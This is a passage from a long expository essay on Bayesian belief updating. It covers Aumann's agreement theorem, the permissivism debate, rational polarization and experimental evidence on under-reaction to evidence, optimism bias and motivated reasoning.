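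They also worked out what happens when the condition holds only in part. Suppose one person puts 70% of her credence on possibilities that the other allows, and 30% on possibilities to which the other gives zero. If they share all their evidence, and it eventually settles every question, she should be 70% confident that they will come to agree and 30% confident that they will end up as far apart as two people can be, with one nearly certain of something the other all but rules out. She should give zero probability to anything in between.

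A second famous result concerns people who share a prior but have different evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

Knowing each other's opinion is not enough to guarantee that two people agree. Aumann gave an abstract example that can be retold with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is either 1 or 4. The card is in fact 1. Anna learns only that it is 1 or 2, so her credence in the claim is 1/2. Ben learns only that it is not 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, yet they still differ. Ben cannot rule out card 3, and if it were card 3, Anna would not know whether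 he had seen a 4, so he cannot be sure that she knows his credence.

Suppose Anna and Ben now tell each other their probabilities. Ben announces 1/3, so Anna learns that the card is not 4. If she had seen that the card was high, she would now know that it was 3, and her probability would drop to zero. She announces that it is still 1/2, so Ben learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 too. They now agree, although neither has said what they saw.

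The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson concluded that honest disagreement is impossible for people who meet Aumann's conditions (quoted in Econlib 2015). Another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, so anyone who ignores it is ignoring evidence. Since people do disagree, at least one condition must often fail. Aumann suspected it was the shared prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought that disagreement between people who respect each other might count against this view. He did not think it was conclusive, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. Wallace and Hampden knew each other's opinions, but each thought the other was incapable of judging the matter fairly.

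### Does evidence permit more than one credence?

Harsanyi's position is close to uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a claim rational. Permissivists deny this. In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Jackson and LaFore distinguish permissivism about belief from permissivism about credence, or degree of confidence, which holds only that more than one credence can be rational on the same evidence. The second is easier to defend, since it is true if two jurors with the same evidence can reasonably put the probability of a defendant's guilt at 70% and 72%.

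Roger White's argument from arbitrariness is the strongest case for uniqueness. As the blog post *Nothing on my mind* (2019) summarises it, if the evidence permitted a different belief, a person could switch to that belief and be just as rational, without having noticed anything new. White compared this to taking a pill. If one pill would make a juror believe that the defendant is guilty, another would make her believe he is innocent, and both beliefs would be rational, she seems to have no reason to study the evidence rather than take a pill at random.

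Permissivists can answer that White describes one person choosing between beliefs, while their thesis may be about two people. The abstract of *Plausible Permissivism* defines the view as allowing *distinct* rational agents to hold different attitudes on the same evidence. A juror with settled standards for weighing testimony is not free to switch verdicts, because the evidence supports only one verdict by those standards, but a juror with different standards may reach a different verdict. White's supporters can then ask why a juror should trust her own standards over a colleague's, and permissivists need to answer that too.

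The best argument for permissivism is that evidence supports a credence only when combined with something else. Demircioğlu discusses a version involving simplicity in *In Defense of Conditional Uniqueness*. If two theories fit the data equally well, one scientist may give more weight to simplicity than another, and the data don't determine how much weight is right. Demircioğlu defends uniqueness but calls this objection "paralyzing" and offers a weaker, conditional thesis in place of uniqueness.

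Probability theory has the same problem with first priors. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin except that it has landed heads once. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, her probability for heads on the next toss should be 2/3. Many statisticians prefer to start with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to strongly biased coins and leads to 3/4. Both priors have a respectable mathematical rationale. Until someone shows that one of them is irrational, permissivism about credence looks more plausible than uniqueness, at least where evidence is scarce.

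### How one denial can move two people in opposite directions

Different priors explain why people may still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but they do not by themselves explain belief polarization, in which two people's beliefs move further apart. For beliefs to polarize, the two people must also disagree about what the evidence indicates.

Suppose there is a rumour that a bank is short of money, and two customers each think it is 50% likely to be true. The bank's spokesman denies it. The first customer expects spokesmen to deny false rumours and keep quiet about true ones. The second thinks that banks in trouble are the most likely to issue denials.

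| Customer | Chance of a denial if the rumour is false | Chance of a denial if it is true | Likelihood ratio (true to false) | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 50% | 20% |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3/2 | 50% | 60% |

Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same ten-second statement. Nielsen and Stewart proved the general result that a piece of evidence polarizes two people exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the less confident person and above 1 for the more confident one.

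The customers could arrive at the figures in the table while agreeing about how honest and dishonest people behave. Suppose both think that an honest spokesman always tells the truth and a dishonest one always says the opposite. The figures then follow if the first customer is 80% confident that the spokesman is honest and the second only 40%. Repeating the denial every morning for a year would not change either customer's view any further, because an honest man at a sound bank and a liar at a failing one would say the same thing each day. The customers would agree completely about what he would say the next day but still disagree about the bank. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees agreement about the bank only if the evidence eventually includes something that would settle the matter, such as the bank failing to pay.

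People who begin with equal trust in a source can also come to trust it to different degrees. Suppose two other customers are both 80% confident that the spokesman is honest, but one is already 90% sure that the bank is in trouble and the other only 10% sure. After the denial, the first customer's credence that the bank is in trouble falls to 69%, and her confidence in the spokesman's honesty falls to 31%. The second customer now thinks trouble only 3% likely and is 97% confident that the spokesman is honest. Next he denies an unrelated rumour, that a local branch will close, which both customers had thought 50% likely. The first customer's credence that it will close rises to 69%, and the second's falls to 3%. They had agreed about the branch and had once trusted the spokesman equally, but they now disagree about both because they disagreed about the bank. Hampden's growing conviction that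 Wallace was a swindler could have worked in the same way.

### Which Bayesian networks allow polarization

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, the psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used Bayesian networks to investigate which kinds of problem have this feature. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it. In the simplest network, an arrow runs from a hypothesis H to the data D, as when a disease affects the result of a test. The other networks add a third variable, V.

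They assumed that two people agree on the network and all its conditional probabilities, such as how often each disease produces each test result. The two may differ only in their priors for the variables at the top, which have no arrows running into them. Under these assumptions, the eight networks they studied fall into two families.

In five of the networks, every path from a top variable to the data passes through the hypothesis. Both people must then agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, so they share a likelihood ratio and move in the same direction. This rules out both polarization and convergence, in which the more confident person becomes less confident and the less confident person becomes more so. Any network that permits one permits the other, although many psychologists had assumed that only convergence could be rational.

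The remaining three networks contain a path to the data that bypasses the hypothesis:

- V and H both affect the data. In the bank example, V is the spokesman's honesty.
- V affects both H and the data, and H has no effect of its own on the data.
- V affects both H and the data, and H affects the data as well.

Jern and colleagues illustrate the first of these with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones has them and concludes the opposite. Even when the researchers set the probabilities in these three networks at random, the two simulated people's beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials.

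They then applied the idea to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not, and both groups became more confident in their original views. In their model, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks most experts probably believe it does not. Bob is 80% confident that it does not, but thinks most experts probably believe it does. Both assume that a study finds the truth 90% of the time when the experts are right, but only 50% of the time when they are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Two conflicting studies are therefore about 2.8 times as likely if the experts are wrong as if they are right, so both Alice and Bob take the conflict as evidence against the experts. Because they disagree about what the experts believe, Alice's confidence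 that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

Nobody asked the participants in 1979 what they thought the experts believed, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that their model describes what happened. The model shows that polarization in such an experiment doesn't prove irrationality. This conclusion is useful but limited, since someone free to invent background beliefs could justify almost any change of mind. There are exceptions, however, and no prior can justify a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

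To test whether people reason this way, the researchers gave 417 online participants a problem that controlled their background beliefs. A patient had one of four invented diseases from two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants judged which class was more likely, then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, the first result pointed to a very common disease in the favoured class and the second to a rare disease in the other class. A good reasoner should dismiss the second result as a probable error and become more certain of the favoured class. When the researchers reminded participants that both tests could not be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain.

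Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 314 American adults and found a similar pattern. In their study, 45% became more certain, compared with 31% in the control condition. An ideal reasoner who started at 65% would have risen to 83%, but on average participants became no more certain than the control group. They lost confidence much more readily when the test results called for it. A simulated reasoner that could keep only two possibilities in mind at once matched their answers best. So people can polarize for good reasons, but in this task they polarized less than ideal reasoners would have.

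### Predictable polarization and ambiguous evidence

The roulette player breaks the rule, followed by every Bayesian in the examples so far, that a person cannot expect evidence to raise her credence on average. The second bank customer thought a denial and a confirmation equally likely, and she would have gone up to 60% after a denial and down to 40% after a confirmation. Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will go. A student who knew the pattern Cohen described could have guessed, before choosing between Oxford and Harvard, what she would come to think of the analytic/synthetic distinction.

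In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argued that predictable shifts in opinion can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person cannot be sure how confident it should make them. In his main example, a coin toss decides whether people see a string of letters and gaps that can be completed to make a word, such as "P?A?ET", or one that cannot. Someone who spots "planet" knows at once that there is a word. Someone who spots nothing may have missed one, so Dorst thinks she should become only modestly less confident that there is a word. Successes therefore raise confidence more than failures lower it, and on average people become more confident that there is a word. If one group gets a real word when the coin lands heads and another gets one when it lands tails, the first group will on average become more confident in heads and the second in tails. Dorst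 ran the experiment, and the groups' average opinions did move apart. He suggested that political partisans do something similar when they search the other side's evidence for flaws, since a flaw is obvious once found but a failure to find one is hard to interpret.

One objection is that "I looked and found nothing" is perfectly clear evidence. Suppose a woman knows that she spots half of the words that are there. On a quarter of tosses she will find a word, and her credence that there is one will rise to 100%. On the other three-quarters she will find nothing, and by Bayes' rule her credence should fall to 33.3%. Her average is then (1/4 × 100%) + (3/4 × 33.3%) = 50%, which is where she started. According to this objection, someone whose average goes up has made the ordinary mistake of underreacting to her failures. Dorst's account therefore depends on the disputed premise that a rational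 person can remain unsure what her evidence supports even after allowing for her own record. His experiment cannot settle the dispute, because it measured how people's credences changed, not whether those changes were rational.

### Resisting an argument one cannot answer

The people in these examples can judge the evidence themselves, but often people can't. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, argues that this explains much of what looks like indifference to evidence. Most people defer to others on subjects such as unemployment or evolution, believing what a source they trust believes without weighing the evidence themselves. If an acquaintance who cannot find work says that the economy is collapsing, a person who has taken her view from economists may sympathise with him but keep her opinion. She can reasonably assume that the economists would already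 have taken his experience into account if it were typical.

Levy was replying to Joseph Sommer, one of the psychologists behind the two-stage account, who had suggested that people resist counterevidence because they hold only a small part of the widely scattered evidence for their beliefs. Levy points out that a mathematical proof is entirely on the page, yet most people still need a mathematician to tell them whether it is valid. The same is true of the Monty Hall problem, a short probability puzzle that misleads even some mathematicians. He thinks people without expertise should usually change their minds only on strong evidence that the experts have changed theirs, never held the view, or are unreliable.

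Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that he found Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe, and to refuse to change his mind even when he has no answer to an argument.

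His justification is Bayesian. If false theories come with arguments as convincing as those for true theories, then a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should stick with his prior. In practice the ratio will usually be somewhat higher. Suppose that someone gives a strange theory a credence of 5%. She thinks that an argument this convincing would turn up with probability 0.9 if the theory were true and 0.6 if it were false, because clever people can make a case for almost anything. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, the odds go from 1 to 19 to 1.5 to 19, and her credence should rise to about 7%. Anyone watching would see a woman who has lost the argument and hasn't changed her mind, but she has responded correctly. (Alexander went further than this, saying he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. The calculation does not support that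 unless the ratio is exactly 1.)

An expert may be justified in responding quite differently to the same argument. If she can spot the flaws in most false arguments, so that only 5% of false theories would come with an argument she found this convincing, her likelihood ratio is 18, and her credence should rise from 5% to 49%. How strongly the same argument supports a theory therefore depends on the reader's ability to catch mistakes.

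This defence works equally well for false beliefs. The woman will still stop at 7% even if the 5% theory is true. A person who grew up among flat-earthers, and has often heard clever people argue for nonsense, can treat a geometry lesson as Alexander treats Velikovsky. Levy notes that people defer to politicians on their own side, whom they take to be competent and to share their values, so partisans with opposite opinions may each be following his advice. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks the habit is a useful safety valve for most people, but he is glad that some never acquire it, because only they can find out that something everybody believes is wrong.

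## Experiments in which the correct change of belief can be calculated

When an argument fails to persuade someone, an observer usually can't tell whether she reasoned badly or, like the woman who stopped at 7%, reasoned well from her own experience. In the 1960s, psychologists avoided this problem by using puzzles like the earlier ones about decks of cards and jars of marbles, often with two bags of red and blue poker chips. Participants know the prior and can work out the likelihood ratio, so each puzzle has a single right answer and the researcher can measure the direction and size of any error.

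### Grether's formula

In 1980 the economist David Grether described these errors by adding two exponents to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (prior odds)ᵈ

If c and d are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A c below 1 means underinference. For example, someone with a c of 0.5 treats a likelihood ratio of 16 as if it were 4. A c above 1 means overinference, and a c of 0 means ignoring the evidence. The exponent d works the same way for the prior. Psychologists call a d below 1 base-rate neglect, because the person gives too little weight to how common or likely something was beforehand.

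Someone can underuse the evidence and still change her mind too much. In the card example at the start, the observer who was 1% confident in deck A should have ended at 14%. If her c and d were both 0.5, she would end at 29%, because underweighting her prior would raise her confidence more than underweighting the cards would lower it. Base-rate neglect could even move her belief in the wrong direction. With a d of 0.5 and a c of 1, a prior of 1% counts as about 9%, so a card that halved the odds on deck A would leave her at about 5%, above the 1% she started with.

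If the prior odds are 1 to 1, d makes no difference, since 1 to any power is 1. Researchers who want to measure c alone therefore make the two bags equally likely.

### How far people move

Benjamin pooled 16 papers that used problems of this kind and estimated that c was 0.20 on average, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. With a likelihood ratio of 16, someone who started at 50% would move to 64% or 74% at those values, when the correct answer is 94%. People did much better when they saw only one chip or card. Their c then averaged 0.70, or 0.86 with payment, although the 0.86 comes from only seven problems.

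A card problem shows why people make larger errors with larger samples. Kahneman and Tversky gave different groups the same two decks but drew different numbers of cards, always with twice as many marked "a" as "b". The last column of the table below gives the c that would produce each median answer.

| Cards drawn | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 "a", 2 "b" | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
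| 8 "a", 4 "b" | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 "a", 20 "b" | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The median participant seems to have judged by the proportion of "a" cards, which was two-thirds each time, and ignored how many there were. Sixty cards should have made everyone practically certain, but half the participants were no more than 70% sure. Evans and Dusoir found something similar in 1977, when they asked students whether 8 heads in 10 flips was stronger evidence of a biased coin than 70 heads in 100. The 100 flips are far stronger evidence, but more than two-thirds of the students chose the 10. Kahneman and Tversky's result was extreme. In most later experiments people paid some attention to the size of the sample, but too little, which counts against Lyell's hope that enough evidence will bring agreement.

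We also can't learn much from an average c about whether everyone moves in the right direction, because Grether's formula doesn't allow c to be negative. In a 1967 experiment, Pitz, Downing and Reinhold showed people a series of chips and asked for a new answer after each one. When a chip pointed away from the bag a participant already favoured, many participants kept the same answer or became more confident in that bag. The researchers suggested that someone who thinks she is looking at a bag that is 80% red expects an occasional blue chip, so a blue chip doesn't seem to count against her view, and she forgets that it is four times as likely to come from the other bag.

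Pitz later found that this error almost disappeared when participants could not see their previous answer, which suggests that they had been reluctant to back down. But in an experiment by Beach and Wise, people who answered after every chip ended up with almost the same beliefs as those who answered only at the end.

The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modeled a person who follows Bayes' rule but has a fixed chance of mistaking any signal against her current view for support. If that chance is high enough, or the signals are weak enough, she may become certain of the wrong answer even after an endless series of observations. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people read each observation correctly.

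### Weak evidence and strong evidence

When participants in the early experiments saw a single chip or card, the evidence was never very weak, because at least 60% of the better-matching bag or deck was always of that colour or suit. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 people that a computer had picked either a green deck or a purple deck at random, then showed them one card from it. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had an equal majority of diamonds. The majority suit's share of the deck varied from 50.5% to about 95%, and the decks had 337 or 1,665 cards so that participants could not easily calculate the answer.

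Nearly everyone changed their beliefs in the right direction. But on average, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The average response switched from overinference to underinference when the majority suit made up about 64% of the deck.

Treating one weak signal as twice as strong as it is produces only a small error. On the curve that the researchers fitted to the answers, a card that should take someone from 50% to 50.5% takes her to about 51%, whereas a card that should take her to 95% takes her only to about 88%. The small errors from weak signals could still add up for someone who reads dozens of trivial news items a day.

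To explain the pattern, Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. A voter who reads that her candidate has gained in a poll knows that his chances have improved, but not by how much. If she had no idea at all, the sensible thing would be to treat every poll as moderately informative, which would mean overreacting to weak polls and underreacting to strong ones. Someone with a rough estimate should do the same to a lesser degree, by shrinking her estimate towards a typical strength. In one version of the model this gives a simple formula, in which strength means the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

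average perceived strength = k × (true strength)ᵝ

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and gets closer to 1 as people's estimates become more precise. In the card experiment, k was 0.88 and β was 0.76.

The model predicts that people with noisier estimates will show more of the pattern, and several rough measures of noise are consistent with this. The pattern was stronger in people whose answers varied more from question to question, in people who scored lower on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds, before anyone had much practice. These are correlations, so they don't prove that shrinkage is the cause. The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that people dislike answering "50%". When both decks had the same mix of cards, so the card gave no information, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%.

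The model assumes that people know which conclusion the evidence supports, so it does not cover mistakes like the one made by Carpenter, who took evidence that the water was curved as evidence that it was flat.

### From card decks to basketball and share prices

Because a problem about 337 playing cards is a lot like a maths exam, the same researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after a player made or missed a shot. They took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games in the NBA, the American professional league. A basket early in a game changes a team's chance of winning only a little, but the same basket near the end can change it a lot. The fans took this into account, but not enough. They gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of what they deserved.

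In real betting nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, so the researchers needed a test that works without it. They measured a market's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability implied by the price. A team at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, which falls to zero when the game ends. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty. If the price stays at 50% until the team wins, the movement is 0.5² = 0.25, the same as the fall in uncertainty. If the price rises to 60% and returns to 50% before the win, the movement is 0.27. One such game doesn't prove that traders made a mistake, but if the average movement over thousands of games is greater than the average fall in uncertainty, they must have been reacting to news that contained little information.

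The researchers applied this test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games, when news is usually weak, and too little later on. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, much as it had among the fans. Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, showed a similar pattern over roughly 20 years. Their prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, but the excess disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks.

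So the pattern does not depend on small stakes or artificial questions. But a market price reflects many people's beliefs, and base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement. Only the experiments with stated odds can show how people weigh the evidence itself.

### Good and bad news about oneself

None of these participants had a reason to hope for the green deck. To study motive, researchers need a question where people want a particular answer and the correct change in belief is known.

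Möbius and colleagues gave people an IQ test, then asked them how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each participant then received four hints. Each hint read either "top half" or "bottom half" and had a 75% chance of being right, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. According to Benjamin, c was 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news. For someone starting at 50%, a good hint would raise her confidence to about 57% and a bad one would lower it to about 45%. The correct figures are 75% and 25%. People underreacted to both kinds of news, and the difference between their responses to good and bad news was much smaller than the underreaction itself.

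As a control, the participants judged a robot's performance from the same kind of hints. Good and bad hints had equal effects, as they should if pride caused the difference. However, that result excludes participants who never revised their beliefs in the right direction or who ever revised them in the wrong one. When the researchers included everyone, good and bad hints about the robot had unequal effects too.

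In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), David Eil and Justin Rao studied how people revise beliefs about their own IQ and beauty. People followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news. After bad news, their answers were harder to predict and depended less on how strong the news was, and they became less willing to learn more. But people responded more to good news only for beauty, not for IQ.

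Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn more from good news or bad news. When Benjamin reviewed them in 2018, three papers had found that people learn more from good news, three that they learn more from bad news (one of these only when people stood to lose money), and five that there was no difference. He could not explain the conflict. The reason wasn't simply that people respond more to evidence for what they already believe, and even experiments with similar designs had produced opposite results.

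Coutts compared how people responded to news about themselves, news about their money and news about something they didn't care about. In all three settings, people responded more strongly to one of the two possible messages than to the other, and the difference was no larger when they had something to hope for. An unequal response is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning unless the researcher also knows how people respond to the same messages when they don't care about the outcome.

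Two experiments with better comparisons point to motive. Drobner and Goerg (2021), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, varied how much people thought a task reflected on them, and people updated more optimistically when they thought it reflected on them more. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found that people responded very differently to good and bad news, and used a control condition to trace the difference to how the news made them feel. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, describes another experiment by Drobner in which people updated optimistically only if they did not expect to find out the truth straight away.

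The hope of money seems to bias people's beliefs less than pride does. In *Belief updating* (2021), Barron gave people a financial reason to hope for one of two outcomes and found no significant difference in how they responded to good and bad news. On average, their updated beliefs were close to what Bayes' rule prescribes.

### Optimism about misfortunes

Psychologists and neuroscientists have mostly used another method. In 2011 Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people how likely 80 unpleasant events were to happen to them, such as having a car stolen or developing Parkinson's disease. They then told them how common each event was and asked again. People changed their estimates more when an event was less common than they had thought than when it was more common. Almost every later experiment of this kind has found the same thing.

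Critics object that an ideal reasoner could produce this pattern. Suppose a woman thinks that 20% of people have a car stolen, and that living on a rough street doubles her odds. She puts her own risk at 33%. If she learns that the true figure for other people is 10%, her estimate should fall by 15 percentage points, to 18%. If the true figure is 30%, her estimate should rise by only 13 points, to 46%. She was wrong about other people by 10 points in each case and reasoned perfectly, but she looks like an optimist because her estimate moves more after good news. A careful owner whose habits halved his odds would look like a pessimist, since his estimate should fall by 5.8 points if the true figure is 10% and rise by 6.5 if it is 30%.

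The objection shows that the original comparison is not enough, but not that optimism is an illusion. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a 2017 study of 27 people, calculated how much each person should have changed their beliefs. The participants changed their beliefs more after good news, although an ideal reasoner in their position would have changed them more after bad news. In other experiments, researchers made up the population figures at random, so chance decided who received good news. People still responded more to good news.

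Garrett and Sharot (2017) responded to this criticism in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They reported that the bias survived three tests and argued that the critics' methods were themselves flawed. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) replied in *Optimism where there is none* with three experiments on events that were neither good nor bad. They found the same unequal updating, even though participants had no reason to be optimistic. The following year, Garrett and Sharot reported that they could not reproduce this result.

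The effect varies with people and circumstances. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, found it for unpleasant events in healthy people but not in people with depression, and their results for pleasant events were inconclusive. eLife's *Positive outlooks* describes an experiment in France in which the effect appeared before and after the Covid pandemic but not during it. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* found no significant difference in its first study, where 43% of participants gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad. If people generally believed what cheers them up, we would not expect so much variation.

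### Messages that say nothing about their own truth

The economist Michael Thaler found a neater way to separate motive from prior belief. He gives people a message that should not change their minds at all, so that any consistent change must come from something else. He published the method in 2024, in a study of trust in news, and also used it in Thaler (2022), *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*. One of the questions there was what percentage of children with a certain form of leukaemia survive for at least five years. The experiment then went as follows:

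1. The participant gives her median guess, the figure that she thinks is as likely to be too low as too high. She earns more if it really is her median. Suppose she says 60%.
2. The computer picks one of two sources at random without telling her which. True News always tells the truth and Fake News always says the opposite.
3. The source tells her either that the answer is greater than 60% or that it is less.
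4. She says how likely it is that the message came from True News.

Suppose the message says "greater". True News would send it if the answer were above 60%, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60%. She thinks both are equally likely, because 60% is her median. So each source had a 1/2 probability of sending this message, and its likelihood ratio is 1. She should still think the two sources are equally likely and should not change her guess about leukaemia.

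This works only if the message compares the answer with her median. If she had actually thought there was a 70% chance that the answer was above 60%, she would have expected an honest source to say "greater", and she should have been 70% confident that the message came from True News. Using her median cancels out her prior, which avoids the problem, described by Druckman and McGrath, that a sceptic who distrusts scientists can look just like one who dislikes their conclusions.

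In the leukaemia question, "greater" is good news. On questions like this, about topics such as infant mortality, world poverty and other people's happiness, more than 1,500 participants rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On political questions, they rated a message 5.3 points more likely to be true if it favoured their party. They rated a message about their own performance in the experiment 8.5 points more likely to be true if it said they had done better than they thought.

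Thaler concluded that, to have an effect, a message must not only make people feel better but also touch their self-image, their standing with others or something they may need to argue for. A critic could answer that the good news may have been too weak to have an effect, because most people want to be clever more than they want lower infant mortality in other countries. In a separate survey, most people expected such news to make others happier, but this does not show how much happier.

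The method also depends on people reporting their true medians. Someone who guesses a low score for herself out of modesty, but expects a higher one, would have good reason to trust a message that she did better. Paying people for accuracy discourages this but can't rule it out. Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that motive affects belief directly, though the effect on political questions was only about 5 points.

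Thaler's messages were useless by design, so they can't show how people respond to informative ones. The political scientist Seth Hill tested this in *Learning Together Slowly* (2017) by giving participants hints of known reliability about whether statements of political fact were true. On average, participants changed their beliefs about 73% as much as Bayes' rule required. They changed them by close to the required amount when a hint agreed with what they already believed, and by too little when it didn't. But this bias was too small to make the two sides' beliefs diverge, and both sides moved towards the truth. The result supports the direction claim on a subject where many people would expect it to fail, at least when the source is known to be reliable and there is a small reward for being right.

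### When more than one explanation fits

In everyday life, people often have to decide what evidence means before they can judge how strong it is. Qiao included this problem in a version of the old experiment that used two carts, each with an urn X and an urn Y. The urns held different mixtures of purple and orange balls. The computer picked a cart and an urn, showed the participant one ball and asked how likely it was that the ball came from an urn X. The participant did not know which cart the computer had picked, so the same ball could be explained differently depending on the cart.

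Suppose the first cart holds an urn X in which 90% of the balls are purple and an urn Y in which 30% are. In the second cart, the figures are 20% for X and 60% for Y. A purple ball is drawn from one of the four urns, each equally likely to be chosen. The urn is 75% likely to be X if it is in the first cart, and 25% likely if it is in the second. The first cart also explains the purple ball better, because 60% of its balls are purple on average, compared with 40% in the second. A Bayesian gives the first cart a weight of 60% and the second 40%, and says that X is 55% likely. Someone who considers only the cart that explains the ball better will say 75%. If she wants the urn to be Y and so favours the second cart, she will say 25%.

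More than 60% of Qiao's participants averaged over the carts, more or less as Bayes' rule requires, and about 17% picked the best fit. He then gave everyone a reason to hope for X by paying more when it was the chosen urn. Confidence in X rose by 1.7 points overall, but by 8.4 points among those who picked the best fit and by only 0.5 among the averagers. The averagers' result fits the two-stage account described earlier, in which wishes affect how people interpret evidence but not how they update on it. The experiment is less helpful for estimating how common wishful switching is, because about a third of participants counted as picking the best fit under a different statistical method.

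Wishes may also cause mistakes that look like confusion. In *Motivated Errors* (2024), the economists Christine Exley and Judd Kessler showed that people make more of the mistakes usually blamed on inattention or poor arithmetic when those mistakes give them an excuse to be selfish. A c below 1 may therefore reflect a motive when someone benefits from underreacting to the evidence. But such motives can hardly explain why people underreact to playing cards.

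In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) gives wishes a much larger role. He proposes that the mind first works out a Bayesian probability unconsciously, then chooses a belief as if placing a bet, weighing what it would gain or lose by holding the belief if it were true and if it were false. In his example, a person's evidence makes dramatic climate change only 20% likely. Believing in it is worth 10 to her if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value is (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.6. If believing that it is a hoax has an expected value of only 2, she will believe in climate change. The same evidence might lead an oil executive with a lot to lose to the opposite belief.

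This theory has no new data behind it, and its predictions depend on the assumed payoffs. If the hoax belief in this example were worth 2 whether true or false, she would keep believing in climate change as long as its probability was above zero. With more balanced payoffs, new evidence could change her mind. Under the theory, people can also believe things that their own unconscious estimates make unlikely, whereas Kunda thought that people had to be able to justify what they wanted to believe. Qiao's 1.7 points suggest that money alone does little to change beliefs, although he asked people for probabilities and Rigoli's theory is about which claim they accept.

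### When nobody states the odds

People outside the laboratory rarely learn how reliable their evidence is. A doctor may know how often a test gives a false alarm, but no one can look up how much more likely a politician is to deny a scandal if he is innocent than if he is guilty. In these experiments the reliability is known, so that there can be a right answer, but this removes much of what people disagree about. Participants also have little reason to think that anyone is lying, except when the researcher has told them exactly how often a source will be wrong.

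Some of the errors may come from habits that work well elsewhere. Winkler and Murphy argued in 1973 that in real life one observation often resembles the last, so the tenth adds less than the first. If five neighbours repeat a rumour they all heard from the same person, they provide little more evidence than one. Someone who treats independent draws from a bag the same way will underreact to a large sample. Benjamin is not persuaded that this explains most of the errors. Nobody has good evidence about what everyday observations are generally like, and other researchers have explained a different mistake, the belief that a coin is "due" to land tails after several heads, by assuming the opposite, that real observations tend to alternate.

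Paying people for accuracy and giving them practice both reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. Neither helps a researcher who has to guess the likelihood ratio. Suppose she assumes that a newspaper report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true, while a reader believes the paper would have printed it whether or not the claim was true. The reader will not change his mind, and the researcher will give him a c of 0 even though he has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

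## Experiments with political evidence

Most experiments with political evidence have no right answer to check people against, so researchers compare opposing sides. Many use what *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) calls "matched" information, which is two versions of the same material that are as alike as possible, except that one suits the participant's politics and the other does not. If people judge the two versions differently, their politics seems to have influenced them.

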